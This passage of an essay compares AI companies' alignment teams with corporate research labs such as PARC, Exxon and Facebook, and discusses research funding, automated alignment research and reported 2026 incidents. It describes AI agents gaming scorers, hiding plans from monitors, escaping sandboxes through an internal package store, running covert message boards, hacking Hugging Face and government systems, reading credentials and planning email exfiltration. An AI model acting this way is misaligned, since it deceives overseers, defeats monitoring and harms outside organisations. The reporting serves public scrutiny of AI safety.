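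METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The software entrepreneur and author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than the benchmarks do, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

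OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) nevertheless sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it has already reached its earlier goal of a "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also reports that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

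METR's review of Anthropic gives some independent support, estimating that the company's progress was about double its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other tasks.

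Outside forecasters expect a longer wait for a more demanding kind of system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives very roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050.

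An automated researcher could arrive long before AI that beats professionals in every occupation, so OpenAI and the panel could both be right. The panel has also been cautious about the near term. Its median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success, but METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

A research budget depends on when the company's leaders expect the systems to arrive. If they expect them in two years, they may fund the project in the table. The same project is worth about 0.3 if the wait lasts until 2050. A team funded because leaders expect an automated researcher by 2028 is therefore at risk of losing its budget if none exists by then, and the company's leaders could then make the same calculation as DuPont's.

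### Agents that do alignment research

OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher to be able to work on alignment as well, which would lower K, the cost of a project. The most detailed test so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August. It covers ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy, inventing unsupported claims, and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored).

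For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a fix in parallel. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open model and wrote it up in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored it, and the result went to a forum that all five agents could read. The agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

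The score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests of the same fault. A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a method that left one test no better than before scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

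The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas on seven of the faults. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents had a method that beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20 percent.

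That comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at frontier companies might have done better.

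They also ran a more direct test of whether agents need human guidance. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65 percent in an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72 percent for the released version. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published methods for training open models need. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

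An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150. The gap is smaller for a whole project. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding graphics processors, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. But the agents tested around 150 methods, while the person produced one untested idea.

About 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In a few, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues caught these cases afterwards with a monitor and excluded them, but warn that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

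### Whether cheaper research protects a team

A lower K should let a company fund more research. If agents cut the cost of the project in the table from 10 to 5, the company would fund it even when rivals copy quickly and no mission helps justify it. But rivals can use the same agents. B is only the benefit over what a company could get elsewhere, so it shrinks if any competitor can find a similar remedy in a working day. The old laboratories lost ground in much the same way when companies could buy inventions from universities and start-ups.

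The agents are also best at the alignment research that companies most need, which is fixing known faults that have a clear test, such as ignoring instructions or flattering the user. These faults delay releases, so fixing them was the alignment team's strongest commercial justification. If agents can do this under the supervision of an ordinary product engineer, the company has less reason to keep the team. The research left for people is largely work that no customer would miss for a year.

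People will probably stay necessary for some time. In the August experiments, people chose the faults and the tests, and the agents' fixes were only as good as those tests. When the agents worked against a single test, their results did not generalise. METR's experience with useless AI-designed evaluations suggests that agents cannot yet take over this work. Companies also still need better tests. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had missed the severe misalignment behind its models' security incidents, and it has since added evaluations for that behaviour.

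Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They worry that, even without sabotage, the agents will produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading the company to believe wrongly that its next model is safe. They expect this because much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Chen and colleagues accept that their own results may not extend to such work.

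The boundary may move, however. In an earlier study, Anthropic had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is close to the problem of supervising systems that people cannot check. The agents also outperformed human researchers there. Researchers can measure progress on this problem by hiding the right answers from the weaker model, but they won't have those answers when the systems are more capable than they are.

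In *We still need unfettered research* (1995), Odlyzko gave a reason to keep some researchers even when their discoveries no longer pay. Companies need staff who can judge developments in a field, he argued, and the best way to get them is usually to employ people who do leading work in it. He recalled that few data-networking researchers were surprised by the rise of the internet, and that many had tried to warn their managers, mostly without success. An alignment team could do the same job by judging what the agents produce. But that calls for a small group of experienced people, whom a company could put in the division that trains its models. Cheaper research therefore protects the alignment budget better than it protects the separate team, and much of that budget may go on computing.

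### Too little time to drift

Some corporate laboratories took decades to decline. DuPont's output of papers fell for about twenty years before the company closed its central laboratory. If AI companies build systems that transform research by 2028, one could argue that their alignment teams will not have time to drift towards product work.

This argument depends on drift taking a fixed number of years. Drift more plausibly depends on the number of decisions managers make, since with every release they can borrow researchers for an urgent problem, and with every budget they can ask what the last one achieved. DuPont might have had a handful of such occasions in the time it took OpenAI to release five models. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Even if drift does take a fixed number of years, the argument fails if the slower forecasts are right, because there will then be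 plenty of time for drift to happen.

There is more evidence for the opposite conclusion, that urgency pulls all the work towards the next model. Anthropic's new evaluations test for behaviour its models had just shown. OpenAI says it has moved safety work deeper into the development of each model. Both changes are sensible, but they tie alignment researchers more closely to the release schedule.

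A slowdown doesn't automatically loosen that tie. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and over the following week the computing it gave to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing, leaving little idle capacity for long-term research. The figures do not show how much of that work was alignment research.

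A defender of the companies could reply that drift is harmless when horizons are this short. If the next model or the one after it is the system that matters, making it behave well is the long-term question, and working on anything slower wastes the time that remains. This argument is serious and would justify much of what looks like drift. It has no equivalent at DuPont, where nobody expected the next fibre to leave too little time for slower research.

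The case for short time horizons holds only if the next model's faults are also the faults of later systems. Chen and colleagues doubt this. Some faults are too rare or too minor in today's models for anyone to have built a test, and others may appear only when an agent works for days. A 30-minute experiment can't study a fault that takes days to appear, so agents can try far fewer remedies, and alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A team that works only on the next release will reach those faults last.

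## Research that prevents harm instead of producing inventions

Xerox could count the laser printers it sold, but an alignment team that removes a rare and dangerous fault has no comparable result to show. If a company's model never causes a disaster, its managers can't tell whether the researchers prevented one or whether there was never going to be one. Much of the damage would also have fallen on people outside the company, so the company gets only part of the benefit of preventing it, though it may lose little if rivals copy the remedy.

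### An accident that does not happen

Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each year of causing a serious accident, and research would lower it to 3 percent. Its chance of going five years without an accident would rise from about 77 percent to about 86 percent. Over those five years, a company that skipped the research would probably look as safe as one that paid for it, so a manager who judged by results would see only the money saved.

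Harm-prevention research also produces little that a company can patent, because its results are often facts, for example that a certain kind of training teaches models to cheat.

The funding condition can show how much it matters that the company bears only part of the damage. In this example, with all amounts in millions of dollars, a project costs K = 10 and would cut the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost society 10,000, of which the company would bear 1,000 through lawsuits, repairs and lost sales. The benefit to the company is therefore 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and the benefit to society is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. There is an even chance that the company uses the result (p = 0.5), it has to wait two years (T = 2, with d = 0.85), and it loses nothing when rivals use the result (L = 0). The project is then worth

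- to the company: 0.85² × 0.5 × 20 ≈ 7
- to society: 0.85² × 0.5 × 200 ≈ 72

The company refuses to spend 10 on it, although society would get back about seven times the cost. The company would spend the money if it expected to bear about 14 percent of the damage instead of 10 percent. Lawsuits can raise that share, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in November that AI companies were facing suits over loss of control. But as the legal scholar Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986, nobody can pay more than they own. An accident that bankrupts a company costs its owners the same amount however many people it harms.

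The 2 points are the least certain number in the example. No record of AI accidents is long enough to estimate that number from, so a manager has to rely on an estimate from the researchers who are asking for the money. If he suspects that they have doubled the figure, the project is worth less than 4 to him.

### When a company gains from being copied

L was zero in the example, but it can also be negative, because an accident at one company can bring regulation and public distrust to the whole industry. Suppose a rival's accident would cost the company 500, and the method would cut the rival's risk of one by 2 points. Letting the rival copy the method then saves the company 10, so L = −10. The project is worth 0.85² × 0.5 × (20 + 10), or almost 11, and the company pays for it.

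American electricity companies reasoned similarly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons among operators. However, most of these companies had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by helping each other run reactors well, whereas frontier AI companies compete for the same customers.

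There is some sign that accidents spill over between AI companies too. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published a report on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, was so alarmed by the report that he resigned within days and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The accident also added to the public pressure on both companies.

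L is positive again when a safety method also makes a model more useful. For example, a method that keeps an agent within its instructions prevents accidents and also lets customers give the agent longer jobs, so a rival that copies it can win some of those customers. A company has good reason to pay for such a method and to keep it secret. If a method only prevents accidents, the company has little reason to keep it secret but may not want to pay for it.

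### Research on the harm a company's own products do

Xerox missed a profit by ignoring the graphical interface, but a company can protect its profit, at least for a while, by ignoring a finding that its main product does damage. Acting on the finding would mean changing the product or selling less of it. The finding can also be used in court as proof that the company knew about the damage, so B in the funding condition can be negative. Drug companies have held back unfavourable trial results for this kind of reason.

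Companies' research on the harms of their own products is therefore a closer precedent than PARC for much of what alignment teams do. It also changes the fifth prediction, that the parent company neglects research that doesn't serve its core business. Xerox neglected results that had little to do with copiers, whereas managers may leave a warning about the main product unused because it threatens the core business.

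### Exxon

In July 1977 James Black, a senior scientist at Exxon's research company, told Exxon's top executives that most scientists thought carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was the most likely way people were changing the climate. The next year he wrote that hard decisions about energy might become critical in five to ten years. InsideClimate News, which published many of the internal documents in 2015, found that Exxon responded by funding research.

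Starting in 1979, Exxon used instruments on the supertanker *Esso Atlantic* to measure carbon dioxide in the air and surface water along its route. The company budgeted more than $1 million for the project, which aimed to find out how much of the gas the oceans were absorbing. It also hired climate modellers, who worked with university scientists. A former Exxon scientist told InsideClimate News that the company wanted to be to energy what Bell Labs was to communications. Edward David, the president of Exxon's research company, had worked at Bell Labs.

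Exxon ended the tanker project in 1982, when an oil glut was pushing down prices, and kept the modelling, which was cheaper. That September Roger Cohen, who ran one of its laboratories, wrote that the company's results agreed with the scientific consensus that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. He argued that Exxon had an ethical duty to let its scientists publish, and they did, in ordinary journals. In November the company's environmental staff sent managers a summary, marked as not for distribution outside the company, saying that preventing the warming would require major cuts in the burning of fossil fuels.

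*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the temperature projections that the company's scientists recorded in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average they implied 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists' projections. The company's scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000. Some of the projections came from outside researchers' models, so the result partly reflects how good climate science already was, and a careful reader of the journals could have known most of what Exxon knew.

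In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes found that about 80 percent of Exxon's and ExxonMobil's internal documents that took a position on the question accepted that people were warming the climate. Only 12 percent of the company's paid opinion-style advertisements in the New York Times did so, while 81 percent expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled people and has accused its critics of cherry-picking.

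Meanwhile, Ken Croasdale, an ice researcher at Exxon's Canadian subsidiary, led a team from 1986 to 1992 that studied how warming would affect the company's Arctic operations, the Los Angeles Times reported in 2015. Exxon used climate science to protect its own equipment but not where the science implied selling less oil.

One advantage an alignment team has over Exxon's climate modellers is that a model that deceives people often deceives customers too, whereas petrol works well in a car even though it warms the planet. The comparison with Exxon is closest for faults that would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

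### Facebook

Facebook's civic integrity team, which had about 200 members in 2020, worked on election misinformation, incitement and related problems. Its leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, asked members to promise to put the public's interest before the company's, according to Time magazine. In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, Facebook dissolved the team and spread its staff among other groups.

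Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, took the decision as a sign that the company did not intend to invest in keeping the platform from being dangerous. She left in 2021 after copying thousands of pages of internal documents, which the Wall Street Journal began to report on that September. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, replied that Facebook had merged the team into a larger one, not disbanded it, so that its methods could be applied more widely. Both accounts may be accurate. Facebook kept the staff and many of their tools, but it no longer had the group that had set its own priorities and promised to put the public first.

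In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that were likely to attract comments and reshares. The documents also showed that its data scientists later found this rewarded outrage, and that reshared posts contained an unusually large amount of misinformation and violent content. They proposed removing the boost that the software gave to posts predicted to be reshared in long chains. Facebook made the change for posts about civic matters and health. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Mark Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it to other subjects if that would materially reduce the interactions the company was trying to increase.

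Instagram, which Facebook owns, had studied its effect on teenagers, and one slide from 2019 concluded that it made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company answered that some of the studies had asked only 40 teenagers, and that on every one of 12 problems except body image, the girls who struggled with it more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The company had a point about the studies' limits, since surveys like these measure what teenagers believe about Instagram and can't establish what it does to them, but those limits were a reason to do better research.

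Two weeks after the first articles, Instagram paused its plans for a version for children. In October Facebook also made some internal groups where staff discussed these problems private, to limit leaks. Zuckerberg complained that if people attacked companies for studying their own effects, companies would decide it was safer not to look. His argument was self-serving, but it follows from the funding condition, because a company that expects its research to be used against it values the next study less.

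Both cases became famous because somebody obtained the documents, and companies that quietly acted on a warning tend to leave no scandal. DuPont is a partial counterexample. In 1974 chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s, cut back that research in the early 1980s when regulation seemed less likely, and resumed it in 1986. In March 1988, six months after governments agreed to limit the gases, it announced that it would stop making them. DuPont did act on the science, but its research on substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation.

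### The attack on Hugging Face

The public learned about the attack of July 2026 without a leak from OpenAI. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI spent May and June training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many training tasks, it did not give the models internet access or a way to communicate. But they could use Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network, and on 12 May one agent left a note there for others. Agents then found a way to make the store send requests to the internet for them.

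In July OpenAI gave agents a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck set up a message board on 8 July and within four hours had worked out how to produce the codes without solving the tasks. They wrongly feared the automatic scorer would notice. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three outside investigators, explains that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

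Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer never checked for what they expected it to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including some credentials for its intrusion detection tool.

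OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board, but the people on call let the evaluation continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders who handled that repair did not know what the message board meant. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July.

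This differs from Exxon, where the executives had heard the warning from their own scientists. At OpenAI, the knowledge stayed with people who could not stop the work or didn't see why they should. But the incentives that discourage harm prevention apply here too. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have obviously delayed the work, and if it had prevented the attack, nobody would have known.

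Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. A company that stopped work for every alert would finish nothing. Nobody can fairly judge the decision of 27 June without knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing, and OpenAI has not published that figure. The company did concede that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

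The failure in training was less excusable. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main attacking model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code, and had sometimes earned rewards this way. One agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and got a high score. So the company had been rewarding a milder version of the behaviour for some time, and its records contained the evidence. But it found the pattern using monitors it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

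### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and took no payment. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

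This is far more than Exxon or Facebook allowed at the time. But OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The sighting in late May and the alert of 27 June came before those dates, so the only detailed account of how OpenAI missed its warnings is its own. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report also leaves out the instructions it gave the agents. The omission matters because clearer instructions prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the UK institute's tests.

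METR has since called for broader investigations that would also cover whether a particular part of the training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that these investigations could take weeks or months. That makes them hard to fit between two releases.

OpenAI also could not easily have kept the attack quiet, since Hugging Face had already announced it. It was slower to report a case in Australia. During training in June, its models had gained unauthorised access to several government websites. In the most serious case, an experimental model looking for data on skin medicine spending got into a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details. On 28 September OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have told the authorities about its first findings earlier, according to the Czech site Smartmania's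 *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*.

### Anthropic looks for its own incidents

Anthropic is a better test of whether a company will volunteer bad news, because nobody had accused it of anything. It began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, and reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which described how its Claude models had reached the internet from an outside contractor's test environment and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic urged other AI companies to do similar reviews. Meta later reported that its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

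Anthropic deserves credit for publishing within a week of starting to look, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Greg Casar of Texas argued that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. A rival's disclosure of bad news led Anthropic to find what its monitoring had missed, a benefit that never appears in the accounts of the company that discloses.

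According to the letter, Claude Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A better-isolated network would have prevented the break-ins but would not have fixed the alignment problems.

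Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August contained more bad news that the company could probably have kept private for longer. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It also admitted that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company had not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Exxon's managers, by contrast, had kept a summary of a far better-established danger inside the company. Anthropic's mission may partly explain the difference, but a company about to sell shares to the public also has good legal reasons to disclose what it knows.

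### Whether companies act on warnings

After the damage became public, the companies acted quickly and at considerable cost. OpenAI paused training and tightened its monitoring. It also disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

Warnings that came before any damage had much less effect. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some employees had raised concerns about lax security with the company's leaders and board before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Several concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. In August 2026, a month after the attack, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The employees had worried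 mostly about spies and leaks, so their warnings didn't predict what the agents would do. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. Still, if the report is right, the company reassigned the engineers within weeks of the attack, after employees had been raising concerns for years.

There are exceptions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, before any customer had used it. On 18 November the company described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions. The nuclear operators set up their institute to encourage practices like publishing a near miss within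 weeks.

In each of these exceptions, the finding concerned one behaviour in one model, and the company could fix it without changing its plans for long. Acting on a warning about the direction of research requires a larger change. In the summer of 2026, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, worried that the industry would move to model designs that do more of their reasoning out of sight. He circulated a proposal by Greenblatt for companies to avoid such designs, then helped write a similar one inside OpenAI and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. In September, OpenAI released Astra even though it was harder to monitor.

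Soon afterwards OpenAI began investigating a leak about Astra's design and fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into the attack. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information and denies that it punished them for raising concerns. The three deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. The public evidence isn't enough for outsiders to settle the dispute. Companies do need to protect their designs. Hindustan Times reports that the researchers had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt, which Korbak called a normal security practice in Silicon Valley.

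OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, though an internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring and continuing to work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to outside investigators. If he is right, OpenAI will hear fewer warnings, whatever its reasons for the dismissals.

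By late November the warnings concerned unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. Some employees wanted new training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither company agreed to stop training. Slower releases would not address this warning, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

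## What has happened to safety and alignment teams since 2023

Only people inside the company can warn about models that no customer has seen, and they are easier to overrule when they have no group of their own. The second prediction from lab history is that they will lose that group, because parent companies absorb or close separate research units. OpenAI's record seems to clearly confirm this. In a little over two years, the press reported the end of four groups there that worked on safety or on the company's mission.

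"Disbanded" can mean several things, however. The company may dissolve the team and give its members new managers, the work may stop, or the team may lose its independence, so that it can no longer choose its own questions or object to a release without the agreement of the people whose work it is supposed to check. One can happen without the others. GE never closed its laboratory, but the laboratory lost much of its independence once the business units controlled the project money. Facebook dissolved its civic integrity team but kept most of the staff and methods.

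### Superalignment and the promise of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Of the groups in this section, it was the most like an old corporate laboratory, because no product depended on its results.

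OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike, who led it, announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI closed the team three days later. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also complained that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

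That complaint concerned a promise that Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes as 20 percent of the company's total compute. OpenAI's announcement offered less than that: 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and had 1,000 by 2027, the team would have received 20 units in all, or 2 percent of the later total. Spread evenly, that would have been 5 units a year.

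OpenAI apparently didn't keep even this smaller promise. Fortune reported a few days after the closure that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI could have said it had until 2027 to deliver, but it closed the team with more than three years left. Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the promise, because it published neither the total computing power nor the team's share. By contrast, AT&T's telephone companies paid for Bell Labs out of their revenue, and regulators monitored those payments.

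OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, relaying a CNBC report, adds that some members moved to other teams. Many others left, and Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including John Schulman, a co-founder who had been leading alignment work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April, estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI and that about 16 remained.

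Some of the research continued at Anthropic. Leike joined within two weeks to lead a team on the same problems, including how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model and how AI could do alignment research. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also left OpenAI, later worked on Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers. OpenAI kept doing alignment research too, but the most ambitious part of that work lost its leaders, its budget and about half of its people.

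The history of corporate labs predicted Superalignment's closure better than its cause. At GE and DuPont, research moved towards products for years before anyone questioned the need for a separate laboratory. Superalignment closed before it could go through such a shift. The closure followed a dispute over scarce computing power and came six months after a boardroom fight in which Sutskever had first voted to dismiss Sam Altman. A high K in the funding condition explains the dispute over computing power, but the boardroom fight was peculiar to OpenAI.

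### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next two closures are much weaker evidence about alignment research. The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. The team's economists went to work under the company's new chief economist. Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely, and that neither OpenAI nor any other company was ready for artificial general intelligence.

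A month earlier, on 25 September 2024, Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team, which promoted OpenAI's mission. Platformer reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had moved the group's seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The two closures show that OpenAI readily dissolves small groups that advise the rest of the company.

### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

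OpenAI's Preparedness team, set up in late 2023, measured whether models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Much of this work concerned misuse, but the team also covered models that act on their own, which brings its work close to alignment.

OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders often. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete, which broke the news in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company had by then spread preparedness work across several teams and put governance under a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. OpenAI hired another Head of Preparedness in early 2026.

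The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the claim. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the team's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

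Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody disputes the arrangement, in which senior people in existing teams each own one subject. Nobody seems to have lost a job over it. The two accounts disagree about whether several specialists who report to the same executive are still a team. OpenAI had described its preparedness work in much the same way fifteen months earlier.

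Constantin's more substantial objection is that no single team now considers all of a model's risks together. A model's skills can be more dangerous in combination than separately. An agent that is good at both breaking into computers and improving itself may look tolerable to each specialist. OpenAI could answer that Jain considers the risks together, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety work. It is not public whether anyone below her has the job of combining the assessments.

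In October Madry, who had left OpenAI in May, announced that he was coming back. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI had entered a different regime of progress and that safety had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the pace of AI progress and what it means for the company's strategy. Pachocki had asked him to return, which is some evidence against a general retreat from safety. But OpenAI gave him access to its chief scientist, which is different from giving him a team with its own staff and computers.

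### Safety under the head of research

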